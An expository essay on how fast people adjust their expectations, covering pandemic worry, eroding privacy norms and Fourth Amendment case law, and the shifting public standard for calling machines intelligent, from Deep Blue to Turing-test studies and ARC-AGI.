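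Other precautions became more common. The British surveys recorded an increase in protective behaviour from March 2020 to January 2021, although people's sense of risk was no higher. In Hong Kong, about 99% of people wore masks in both the first and last survey rounds, and the share who avoided social activities rose from 63.8% to 85.7%. About 40% of respondents there reported symptoms of burnout from the third round onwards, so many people took precautions despite being tired of the pandemic. New rules and social pressure probably helped, since the Hong Kong government made masks compulsory in July and limited public gatherings to two people for part of the summer. Wearing a mask also takes much less effort than going months without visitors, so some precautions could become more common while others declined.

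### Weeks or months?

People became alarmed within days. In *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour*, Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020) found that 1,591 Americans became more aware of the risk over the first week of the pandemic. How long the alarm lasted depended on how it was measured.

The emotional tone of posts faded fastest. It peaked in the second half of March 2020 and was still declining in mid-June, so most of the change Dyer and Kolic saw came within about 12 weeks. The tone of the tweets Greyling and Rossouw analysed also began to recover within weeks. Distress in the panel studies eased over roughly two to four months, though not completely in the United States.

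Attention to the virus took longer to fade in Hong Kong. The share of people who often thought about it would have halved in ten or eleven months if it had kept falling at the rate measured between January and September. Judgements of risk also changed over many months, but partly because people corrected early mistakes, and vaccines probably explain some of the decline in Germany. These data don't give a reliable half-life for worry, which hardly fell in Hong Kong over seven months and surged in Taiwan more than two years into the pandemic.

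These times are much shorter than the roughly five years it took for comment on unusual temperatures to fade. One reason may be that a given week of the year comes only once a year, while people saw new figures for the virus every day, about a hundred sets by mid-June 2020. The fading was also easier to reverse. Perceived risk in Britain reached its lowest measured point in July 2020 and was almost back to its March level six months later. For a severe threat that people hear about daily, the data support a timescale of weeks for emotional comment to fade and a few months for general distress, and both are likely to rise again if the danger does.

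## Have people come to expect less privacy?

A common claim about surveillance is that people protest each new form but come to treat it as normal, so they judge the next intrusion against a lower expectation of privacy. If the claim is right, we would expect people to guard their information less over time and to find more intrusion by the police and companies acceptable.

Facebook's News Feed seems to fit this well. Early on 5 September 2006, when most Facebook users were students, the company began showing each user a running list of what their friends had done on the site. Teller, in the Harvard Crimson, called it a digest of information "that had been available all along". Friends could already learn about a student's break-up by visiting the student's profile, but now the news reached all of them without anyone looking for it.

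Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, started a protest group and called the feature "too creepy, too stalker-esque", according to InternetNews' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes*. The group had 284,000 members when the press first reported on it the next day, and Time counted more than 745,000 by Friday morning. That was over a tenth of all users, by the Pepperdine Graphic's estimate.

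The numbers probably exaggerate how strongly people felt. Joining took less than a minute, as Time pointed out. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, noted that the News Feed had helped the protest grow by showing people when their friends joined.

Zuckerberg's first reply began "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." Within days he had apologised and added controls. According to InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem*, users could stop the feed from announcing that they had added a friend, posted a comment or changed their relationship status, though anyone who visited their profile could still see all of it. He refused to remove the feed and told The Amherst Student that it was a good product (*Facebook's feeds cause privacy concerns*). Ten years later it was the main way people used Facebook, according to Fortune (2016).

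So people protested for a few days and then used the feature for years. But this doesn't show that the protesters' baseline moved. They had won some control over what the feed announced, so the feed they kept using wasn't quite the one they had objected to. And if 745,000 people were more than a tenth of users, Facebook had fewer than 7.5 million at the time. It had a billion by late 2012, so over 99% of its users by then had never used the site without a News Feed.

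### What the early users did next

*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) followed 5,076 early members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network from 2005 to 2011. Most were undergraduates when the study began. About once a year, the researchers recorded what each profile showed to a stranger at the university, meaning a member of the network who had no friends on it. The table gives the percentage of the group who showed each item to strangers.

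| Item | Nov 2005 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of birth | 86 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Political views | 60 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Phone number | 34 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| High school | 86 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Hometown | 79 | 14 | 33 | 41 |
| Favourite music | 67 | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Over four years, these people shared less and less of each kind of information with strangers. The claim about normalization predicts the opposite. The snapshots can't show whether the News Feed contributed to the decline. The share of people showing a phone number halved between November 2005 and November 2006, but Facebook also began opening to people outside universities during that year.

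A stricter attitude to privacy is only one possible reason for the decline. Students may have kept the same standard while their audience grew. The number of profiles the researchers found in the network rose from about 6,400 to 22,000 between 2005 and 2011, so the same setting exposed a student to far more people. The students were also getting older, and someone looking for a job has more reason to hide their politics than a first-year student has. Stutzman and colleagues couldn't always tell whether people had hidden an item or deleted it, though surveys from the period suggest that many were tightening their privacy settings.

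The figures then turn upwards in the bottom three rows of the table. In December 2009 Facebook introduced a new privacy interface, and the US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that it overrode some restrictions users had already chosen. In April 2010 the company began turning entries such as hometowns, schools and favourite bands into links to public pages. The screen that asked users to agree had buttons for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later" but no button to refuse, although an option in smaller type let people pick pages one by one.

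The items that became more visible closely match the ones Facebook converted into links. Birth dates and political views, which it didn't convert, continued to disappear from public view. Stutzman and colleagues reasonably conclude that the design, rather than a greater willingness to share, caused the reversal. Most of the converted items had not returned to their 2009 levels by May 2011, so a year or more after the change many people had either not noticed it or not bothered to undo it.

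Meanwhile users were telling their friends more. A profile had over three times as many fields in 2012 as in 2005, and Facebook reported in 2011 that the amount an average user shared was doubling every year. Everything they shared with friends also went to Facebook, and some of it went to the makers of apps. One analysis of about 9,000 popular apps found that they had requested users' birthdays 138 million times, yet fewer and fewer of the Carnegie Mellon group would show a birthday to a stranger on campus. So over these years people became more careful about people they could picture looking at their profile, but less careful, perhaps without realising it, about companies.

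### Refusing to answer

The Facebook users came from one university, and the site kept changing. A better test would ask a broad population the same question for years and count how many people decline to answer. Goldfarb and Tucker (2012) analyzed such a question in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, using about 3.2 million responses to online marketing surveys in the United States from 2001 to 2008. After some product questions, the survey asked for the person's income and offered the option "Prefer not to say". About 15% chose it, while fewer than 0.5% refused any other question.

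Refusals rose by 1.3 percentage points a year. The regression compares people of the same age in different years, so this increase already includes any effect of less private generations replacing older ones. Older people refused more often, with a 4.6-point difference between 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds, and the gap was widening. Based on the published estimates, refusals rose by about 0.8 points a year among 25-year-olds and 1.9 among 65-year-olds.

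Goldfarb and Tucker traced part of the increase to a change in which subjects people considered private. At the start, people were less likely to give their income after questions about health insurance, for example, than after questions about detergent. The difference was 2.4 points, and it shrank by about 0.3 points a year, enough to disappear in seven or eight years. People were becoming as wary of surveys about detergent as of surveys about their health. This change accounts for 24% of the rise in refusals. The rest could reflect a growing dislike of surveys or a change in who was online, and the data can't rule out either.

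Dallman and Totty (2025) compared American counties that got broadband internet at different times. Refusals to take part in the Current Population Survey, which the government uses to measure unemployment, increased immediately after broadband reached a county. The spread of broadband can explain nearly all of the rise in refusals from 1995 to 2008. People who did take part also skipped more questions about private matters. These findings make it less likely that people had simply grown tired of surveys.

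In both studies, people gave away less information as companies gathered more. The blue-dot experiments would suggest the reverse, since students narrowed their idea of "blue" when blue dots became more common. But refusing a survey question is easy and going without a phone is much harder, so someone who won't tell a pollster their salary may still carry a phone that reports their location all day.

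### Caution after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting phone and internet data on an enormous scale. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the leak, but they dropped immediately in June 2013 and then trended downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker similarly found that people made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

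The caution outlasted the headlines and showed no sign of ending after 14 months, when Penney's data stop. A hurricane, by comparison, holds attention for only days or weeks. But the number of people who read about terrorism also depends on the news, and a slow decline in interest would look the same as lasting fear. The immediate drop is stronger evidence of caution because it coincided with the leak.

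### A legal test that might undermine itself

In the United States, how quickly people get used to surveillance could affect their legal rights. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to carry one out. From 1928 until 1967, the Supreme Court held that listening in on a conversation without entering someone's property was not a search. Reason's *In Chatrie, Neil Gorsuch reiterates his critique of 2 dubious Fourth Amendment doctrines* (2026) describes the case that changed this, *Katz v. United States*. The FBI had attached a listening device to a phone booth that a suspected bookmaker used, and the Court ruled that this was a search. Justice Harlan added a test that later courts adopted: the amendment applies when a person expects privacy and society is prepared to recognise the expectation as "reasonable".

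Critics object that the test is circular. As Marinotti explains in *Escaping Circularity*, courts and society's expectations are each presumed to follow the other. If the police start filming back gardens with drones and people get used to it, they stop expecting privacy there, and a court can then say that the filming invades no reasonable expectation. A government could remove the protection by surveilling people a little more each year and making sure they knew about it.

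In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that the police could now enter any home without a warrant. The Court wrote that people might then stop expecting privacy at home, and that in such a case a court should ask what they ought to be able to expect.

### Did a famous ruling change what people expect?

Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow court rulings. They chose *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court was about to decide whether the police needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they had arrested. On 25 June 2014 the justices ruled unanimously that they generally did, which surprised many people and made the front pages.

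The researchers surveyed 700 American adults two weeks before the ruling, 751 others a week after it, another 1,399 about eleven months later, and 1,294 in the summer of 2016. Each person imagined an arrest and considered eight ways of searching the suspect's phone and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in his car. For each search, they said whether the suspect would reasonably expect it and whether the police would need a warrant. Separate questions asked whether other kinds of surveillance would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score means people expect more privacy.

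| | 2 weeks before | 1 week after | About 1 year | About 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone searches on arrest | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches on arrest | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Switching on a laptop's webcam remotely | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| Facial recognition at a sports event | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
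| Getting emails from an internet provider | not asked | 3.26 | 2.96 | 3.07 |

The ruling raised expectations about phones by 0.21 points. The share of phone searches that people thought needed a warrant rose by 6 percentage points, or about half a search out of the eight. Expectations changed only among the 40% of the sample who said they had heard of the ruling. The effect was gone within eleven months. Kugler and Strahilevitz say that expectations snapped back within months, but there was no survey between the first week and the eleventh month, so nobody knows how many months it took.

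Most people seem to have forgotten the ruling. By the third survey, only 21% said they had heard of it. At the end of each later survey, the researchers told everyone what the Court had decided and asked about phones again. Among those who hadn't known, the score rose from 2.83 to 3.67. Some were probably repeating what they had just read, but the increase suggests that people would have expected more privacy if they had kept the ruling in mind.

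Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that circularity is a myth, at least over a few years. Their data show that one announcement, even a prominent one, doesn't reset how much privacy the public expects. They also cite older surveys in which people still thought it highly intrusive for the police to examine bank records, though the Supreme Court had approved the practice many years before.

The evidence is weaker against the worry that people slowly come to expect less privacy. *Riley* gave people more privacy, while the critics fear what happens when people lose it, and Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that gains and losses might work differently. Most people also don't experience a ruling directly. Americans' baseline for temperature moved because they repeatedly lived through unusual weather, whereas few people have the police search their phone even once. Kugler and Strahilevitz make the same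 point in their own defence, arguing that people can't get used to police methods they never see.

That defence works better for bank records than for cameras. Expectations of privacy around webcams, facial recognition and email fell over the two years, and *Riley* can't be the reason, because it should have raised them. The researchers describe these shifts as going in the wrong direction for the circularity theory, which says that expectations follow the courts, but renormalization would explain the direction. The drops are small, between about 0.2 and 0.3 points. Expectations about some other practices, including GPS tracking of cars and the collection of phone location records, did not move. Expectations about cameras in parks did not change significantly either, though people see those cameras often. With about a dozen measures, one or two could shift by chance. Two years of data from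 different samples can't establish a trend, but it would be wrong to cite this study as proof that expectations never decline.

The question "Would he reasonably expect the police to do this?" is also ambiguous, because it can be about what is likely or what is fair. Kugler and Strahilevitz noticed that people expected different amounts of privacy for a man arrested for attempted murder and a man arrested for possessing cocaine, yet gave the same answers about warrants. They suspect that some people were predicting what the police would bother to do. Similarly, a person who expects to be filmed at a football match may have learned that stadiums film people without coming to approve of it.

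### Do courts follow the public anyway?

For surveillance to erode the law as critics describe, judges would also have to consider what people expect. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) examined how lawyers use surveys of privacy expectations in briefs and how courts respond, and found that few courts have embraced such research. In *Chatrie*, the June 2026 case that Reason reports on, Justice Gorsuch wrote that "nobody knows" whether the *Katz* test concerns what people actually expect or what they should expect, and that the Court is badly placed to determine either.

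*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned Location History, a Google service that logs a phone's location about every two minutes. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, the police obtained a warrant for data on every phone within 150 metres of the building, which led them to Okello Chatrie. A panel of the appeals court ruled that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data he had "voluntarily exposed to Google", but the Supreme Court held that he did. Hundreds of millions of people had switched the service on, so if widespread use lowered the legal protection, the Court should have found that obtaining the data was not a search.

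The majority relied on principles that go back to the country's founding, such as putting obstacles in the way of "a too permeating police surveillance". It called these principles "guideposts", in a passage reproduced on the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's blog, TeachPrivacy (2026). Justice Kagan also wrote, as CyberScoop reports, that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. John Wrench, a lawyer whose article Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court's New Katz* (2026) summarises, argues that the Court now applies the *Katz* test in the light of founding-era principles, and that nearly all the decisions illustrating this approach date from John Roberts's time as chief justice. If he is right, the justices are using a fixed baseline, much as climate scientists measure warming from a fixed set of years,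 and the public's shifting sense of normal matters less to the law than the critics feared. The justices' own sense of what is normal could still influence how they apply an eighteenth-century principle to a phone.

American law has arguably failed people in a different way, by treating them as if they had accepted things they never did. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a third party, such as a bank or a phone company. This rule applies even if public expectations of privacy have not fallen. Gorsuch doubts that most Americans believe they have no privacy in records held by their bank, doctor or pharmacist, and the surveys on bank records support him. *Chatrie* narrowed this doctrine but did not abolish it.

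### Acceptance or resignation?

According to the *Chatrie* opinion, Google repeatedly prompted users to turn Location History on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Someone who turned it on after several prompts may still dislike being tracked, so using the feature is weak evidence that people expect less privacy.

*The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), by Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, describes people as resigned when they want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example by writing privacy policies that few people can understand. Resigned people stop complaining and keep using the service, so, as with silence about the weather, data on comments or usage can't distinguish them from people who are content.

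Surveys can separate the two by asking people how much control they want and how much they think they have. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy surveyed about 1,500 American adults. They found that 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. The 58% who agreed with both statements counted as resigned. So large a group is hard to explain if people willingly trade their data for discounts and free services, as companies usually say.

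The Pew Research Center's surveys suggest that the discomfort has lasted. In 2019, 79% of Americans were concerned about how companies used the data they collected, and in 2023 the figure was 81%. Concern about the government's use of data rose from 64% to 71%. If people had been getting used to data collection, these figures should have fallen. Over the same period, the share who said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data grew from 59% to 67%. In 2023, about six in ten doubted that anything they did to protect their privacy would make much difference.

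People's views also depend on who is watching. In Pew's 2019 survey, 56% of Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, but only 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers. A single national figure for acceptance of facial recognition would hide most of these differences. AI adds a new use for data people have already handed over. In 2023, about eight in ten Americans who had heard of AI told Pew that companies' use of it would lead to people's information being used in ways they would not be comfortable with. This judgement about companies doesn't show what the same people would type into a chatbot.

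Answers like these take little effort to give, and some people who say that they want control would not spend five minutes to get it. A fairer test is whether people protect themselves when it is easy, as we would expect if they were resigned to having less privacy rather than content with it. The Carnegie Mellon students had simple settings for hiding their profiles and used them more each year, until the company made it hard to refuse. Marketing survey respondents had a "Prefer not to say" button, and more of them pressed it every year. This evidence suggests that many people still wanted as much privacy as before but had lost the means to protect it. However, the evidence on behaviour is mostly from before 2012, and people who have never known a phone without tracking may not feel that they have lost anything.

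## What happens to public judgement when machines gain a new ability?

As machines have become more capable, people seem to have changed the standard they judge machines by, whereas many people went on wanting as much privacy as before while surveillance grew for years. Once a machine does something that people had taken as a sign of intelligence, they stop counting it as one. Researchers call this the AI effect. Someone who discounts each new ability could watch machines take over a great deal without thinking that much had changed.

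The American computer scientist Larry Tesler put the idea into words around 1970. In his *CV*, Tesler notes that people usually quote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed the usual version in a bestselling book in 1979.

The two versions of Tesler's saying describe different changes. In the misquotation, only what counts as AI research changes. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a history of such sayings, gives the example of programs that factor polynomials and integrate functions, which began as AI research and became part of the study of algorithms once they worked well. Researchers could reclassify them without changing their minds about whether integration takes intelligence. Tesler meant that people narrow their idea of intelligence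 itself to exclude what machines can do.

Most of the early sayings that O'Toole collected are about what people call AI. The best known, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The earliest attribution O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death, so he may never have said it. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979) is closer to Tesler. Each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, McCorduck wrote, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, suggested in 2002 that a piece of AI stops seeming magical once researchers work it out, so people call it just a computation.

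These people worked in AI or wrote its history and had reason to feel that critics undervalued the field. Their remarks are good evidence that experts argued this way, but poor evidence about the public.

### Chess, from thinking to computation

Long before machines played chess well, people wrote about what it would mean if they did. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer might play. He wrote that because people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, not just a chess player.

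In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. It could only play chess. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes how chess, until then a stand-in for thinking, suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence. By 2006 a program on an ordinary PC could beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

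Most people took Shannon's second option and narrowed their idea of thinking. Hofstadter has since argued that whenever machines reach an ability once thought uniquely human, people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction. His own case was different, because he had made a definite forecast about chess and Deep Blue proved it wrong. The sensible response was to conclude that chess needs less general intelligence than he had thought.

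Whether a test shows intelligence depends partly on how the test-taker gets the answers. A child who beats adults at chess still strikes most of them as clever, because a child can't examine 200 million positions a second, as a chess computer can.

That defence is harder to use for Go, a board game with far too many positions for Deep Blue's method. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, had learned much of its play from examples and practice. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, examines critics who later played down the achievement because AlphaGo wasn't sentient, an objection that replaced the earlier one about brute calculation. Krašovec argues that people deny a task needs real intelligence only after a machine has succeeded at it. This is too strong, since critics of some other tests did object in advance, but it fits the criticism of AlphaGo well.

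### What do people count as AI?

The most quoted survey on this question is the XandY Poll, for which an American research firm questioned 1,527 adults online in November 2023. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) presents it as an example of the AI effect. The last column of the table shows roughly when each technology became familiar and is not part of the poll.

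| Technology | Share who consider it AI | Familiar since about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 61% | 2022 |
| Virtual assistants | 60% | 2011 |
| Humanoid robots that can converse | 58% | Not yet |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | 39% | 1980s |
| Language translation tools | 38% | Late 1990s |
| Navigation apps | 31% | 2000s |

Gustafson and colleagues infer that people stop seeing a technology as AI once it is part of daily life. The older tools score lower, but a single survey can't show that anyone changed their mind. Perhaps few people ever thought of navigation as AI. Some of the scores also don't fit the explanation well. Virtual assistants had been on phones for twelve years but scored the same as chatbots, which most people had known for one year. Humanoid robots, which hardly anyone had encountered, scored slightly lower than both.

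A simpler explanation may be that people use "AI" to mean machines that talk, since the three technologies above 50% all hold conversations and the three below it don't. The linguist Bender (2026) would object to the question itself, because she regards putting chess programs, translation software and chatbots under one name as part of the marketing. On that view, the 69% who didn't count navigation apps as AI may have been rejecting a vague label rather than underrating the software.

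Surveys can avoid the label by asking people what a machine can do. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT higher on thinking than infants, animals and robots, though not higher than adults. They rated it lower on experience, the capacity to feel, than everything except robots. The ratings did not differ between participants who had read a news story describing ChatGPT in human terms and those who had read one describing it as computation. If Brooks were right that calling something a computation takes away the magic, the second group should have rated it lower.

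Stone's result also fits poorly with Krašovec's explanation of the AI effect. Krašovec starts from the idea that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they can't easily imagine one without the other. Because they are sure that a machine isn't aware, they deny that it is intelligent. But Stone's participants attributed a good deal of thought and very little feeling to ChatGPT, apparently without difficulty. Krašovec's examples come from academic critics of AI, who may be less willing than the public to separate intelligence from awareness.

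### What makes someone human

The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested whether news about AI changes what people think it means to be human. They first listed 20 attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten seemed distinctive to people, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humour and being moral. Then 200 people rated humans and AI on each attribute (Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). The raters thought humans were more capable on all 20, slightly so on the shared attributes and much more so on the distinctive ones.

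In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution and the other half read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes. The result held in further experiments, including one in which the researchers only told people that AI was improving.

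Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, but it differs slightly from what Tesler described. They had expected people to downgrade logic and language once machines could use them. Instead, participants gave more weight to what machines lacked and the same weight as before to everything else. This supports the idea that people look for something that sets them apart, but it is not evidence that they dismiss what machines can do.

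The experiments also measured answers given just after reading, so they can't show whether the change lasts a week. Santoro and Monin collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar. They ask whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened, or will get used to each advance.

There seems to be no direct replication, though there are later studies on related questions. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after showing them a chatbot's responses. Afterwards, participants rated their own capacities to act and to feel more highly, but thought those capacities less unique to humans. The sample was small (133 people, according to a psychologist who blogs as pilyoung), and some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

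Both findings can be true, because someone can decide that feelings are more essential to being human and also that humans may not be the only ones to have them. But the second belief makes feelings a worse way to tell people from machines, so the new standard may not last.

How close the machine seems to a person also matters. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people saw a robot that danced and seemed to have emotions. People came to see other humans as less human when the robot's abilities were roughly human, but the effect reversed when its abilities were far beyond human. In Sherif's experiments, near and distant anchors likewise shifted judgements of weight in opposite directions. If the same holds for intelligence, people would stress human distinctiveness more when a machine seems alien than when it seems like one of them.

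### A painting judged beside a machine's painting

With art, researchers can keep the work the same and change only its label. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half of which were labelled at random as AI-made. They rated those images lower on every scale, most of all on price and skill, although over 70% said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

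Later experiments tested how AI art affects the reputation of human artists. In one, 789 people saw two paintings in turn. Some were told that humans had made both, and others that AI had made the first and a human the second. The second painting was the same for everyone, but people judged it more creative when they had been told that AI made the first. A representative sample of 709 Americans showed the same effect with a wider set of images.

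This does not necessarily mean that people felt threatened. Helson's theory would predict it, because an AI-labelled painting that people rate poorly lowers the standard for the next. Participants' attitudes to AI made no real difference to the result, and people with a background in art, whose livelihoods are more at risk, did not react much more strongly. In another of the experiments, people were less likely to accept AI-labelled images as art, but 87% of those who saw only such images still accepted the vast majority of them.

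*Moving the Goal Posts* comes closer to measuring a change in the standard itself. It examined discussions in Reddit art forums and reviews on Artnet, an art news site, and found that after ChatGPT's release, writers gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment, people who first judged an AI-made sculpture also put more weight on such criteria when they judged a human-made one. A simple contrast between a weak work and a strong one would change the ratings but not the criteria, so this is better evidence that people change their standards, even for human-made work.

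The date is the one weakness in the forum evidence. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, wrote text, and programs that made pictures from written descriptions had already become popular a few months earlier. The change in art criticism may therefore have begun before ChatGPT's release, or may have had several causes.

*Defending humankind* (2023) found that people marked down AI-made art more if they believed that creativity is uniquely human, and interprets this as people defending a shaken worldview. They could equally have been applying their belief consistently, since anyone who holds it ought to find less creativity in a machine's picture. The bias against AI work seems durable, at least in experiments. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was very hard to reduce for fiction and other creative writing. PsyPost's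 *Bias against AI art is so deep* quotes a researcher who pooled many studies and found the bias particularly strong online, so it may be weaker in a gallery.

### A famous test, passed quietly

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. If interrogators can't tell, the machine passes. For decades this game, known as the Turing test, was the best-known standard for machine intelligence.

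UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which a machine passed the Turing test. Nearly 500 people, some of them students and others recruited online, chatted with a human and an AI at the same time, usually for five minutes but for fifteen in a replication. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

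The result "barely made the news" in 2025, according to Scientific American. That is a journalist's impression, and nobody seems to have counted the coverage. But in 2014 a far cruder chatbot, Eugene Goostman, made headlines around the world when it fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. By 2025 fluent machines had lost what this report calls their remarkability. Hundreds of millions of people had been talking to chatbots for up to two years, and a laboratory result added little to what they had found out for themselves.

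But there were also good reasons not to be impressed. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, and without that instruction judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. They picked GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so a test on which ELIZA does as well is not measuring intelligence. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

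Others had made this point before any machine passed the Turing test. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) notes that Turing himself discussed the machine's need to make mistakes, and cites a critic who argued in 1993 that the test measured humanity rather than intelligence. Kabbach concluded that systems like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their makers aim for exceptional performance and the test rewards ordinary performance. The forecast was wrong, but the reasoning holds up better, since GPT-4.5 passed only when researchers told it to behave like an ordinary person.

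### Pride, boredom or a bad test?

This can be read in two main ways. In the first, people change the standard for reasons that have little to do with the machine. They may want to protect the idea that humans are special, which is how Tesler explained his saying, or the ability may have lost its novelty. The blue-dot experiments suggest that a standard can also narrow without any motive, when examples of a category become more common. In the second reading, people change the standard because the machine's success taught them that winning at chess or holding a conversation doesn't require general intelligence.

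Both readings predict that people will say "that's not real intelligence" after a machine succeeds. They differ on what should trigger this change in judgement, when it should happen, and in whom.

| If people change the standard because... | The change should follow... | It should be strongest among... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They want humans to be special | News of the ability, at once, even if they never use the machine | People who care most about human uniqueness |
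| The novelty has worn off | Repeated use, gradually | Heavy users |
| The test measured less than they thought | Learning how the machine passed | People who understand how it works |

On this evidence, the change in what people call essential to being human seems to fit the first row. It appeared within minutes of people reading an article, and they hadn't used any machine in the experiment. The reaction to chess seems to fit the third row better, at least among experts. The second row is plausible for the Turing test, but nobody has compared heavy chatbot users with people who have never tried one.

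What people said beforehand is probably the best evidence, because an objection made in 1993 can't be an excuse for a defeat in 2025. Researchers could ask a panel of people to write down now what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, then ask them again after a machine has done it. They could also ask whether people apply the new standard to other people. Someone who calls proving theorems mere pattern matching in a machine but genius in a mathematician needs to explain the difference.

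In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 borrows another check from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A revised standard for intelligence is respectable if it leads to new predictions, and suspect if it only explains away a machine's last success. Astronomers met this test when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Instead of patching the theory, they proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune.

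ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In 2019 the best systems scored about 5% on the first version. OpenAI's o3 model reached about 80% in late 2024. A harder version followed in 2025, and AI systems took about a year to get close to human level. A third, made of interactive tasks, came out in March 2026, and leading models at first scored below 1%. Each version was a public claim about what machines still couldn't do, and anyone could see when the claim stopped being true.

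This is fair to Chollet, but generous as a general rule. A designer who keeps looking for tasks that machines fail at will usually find some, and will be right for a while that machines can't pass each new test. Someone can be right about every test this way and still underestimate how quickly machines are improving. People should also change their view of the machines when a test goes through three versions in seven years and machines beat the second much faster than the first.

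A written definition is harder to change. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under Microsoft and OpenAI's revised agreement of October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any claim to have reached it, because Microsoft's rights depend on whether it has been reached. Scientific American has questioned how the panel will decide. The experts will still judge "most" and "valuable" by the standards of the day.

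### How fast do expectations rise?

Moore and colleagues measured how quickly people get used to changes in temperature, but nobody seems to have done the same for new machine abilities. The evidence on machines consists of single dates, such as 1997, and experiments that last a few minutes.

One theory at least has a place for the number. Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, argue that users take each new capability for granted so quickly that better systems hardly make them more satisfied. They write the adjustment as:

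next expectation = present expectation + γ × (present capability − present expectation)

Frederick and Loewenstein describe this rule, where γ is the share of the gap that closes in each period. Ganuthula and colleagues argue for the model but don't estimate γ.

How much progress surprises people depends heavily on how quickly their expectations adjust. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year. If people close half the gap between their expectations and current capability each year, their expectations settle at a third of current capability. When capability is 12 they expect 4, and a year later, when it is 24, they expect 8. They would be amazed for as long as the doubling continued. If they close half the gap each month, their expectations settle at about 89% of current capability, and the same progress would hardly surprise them.

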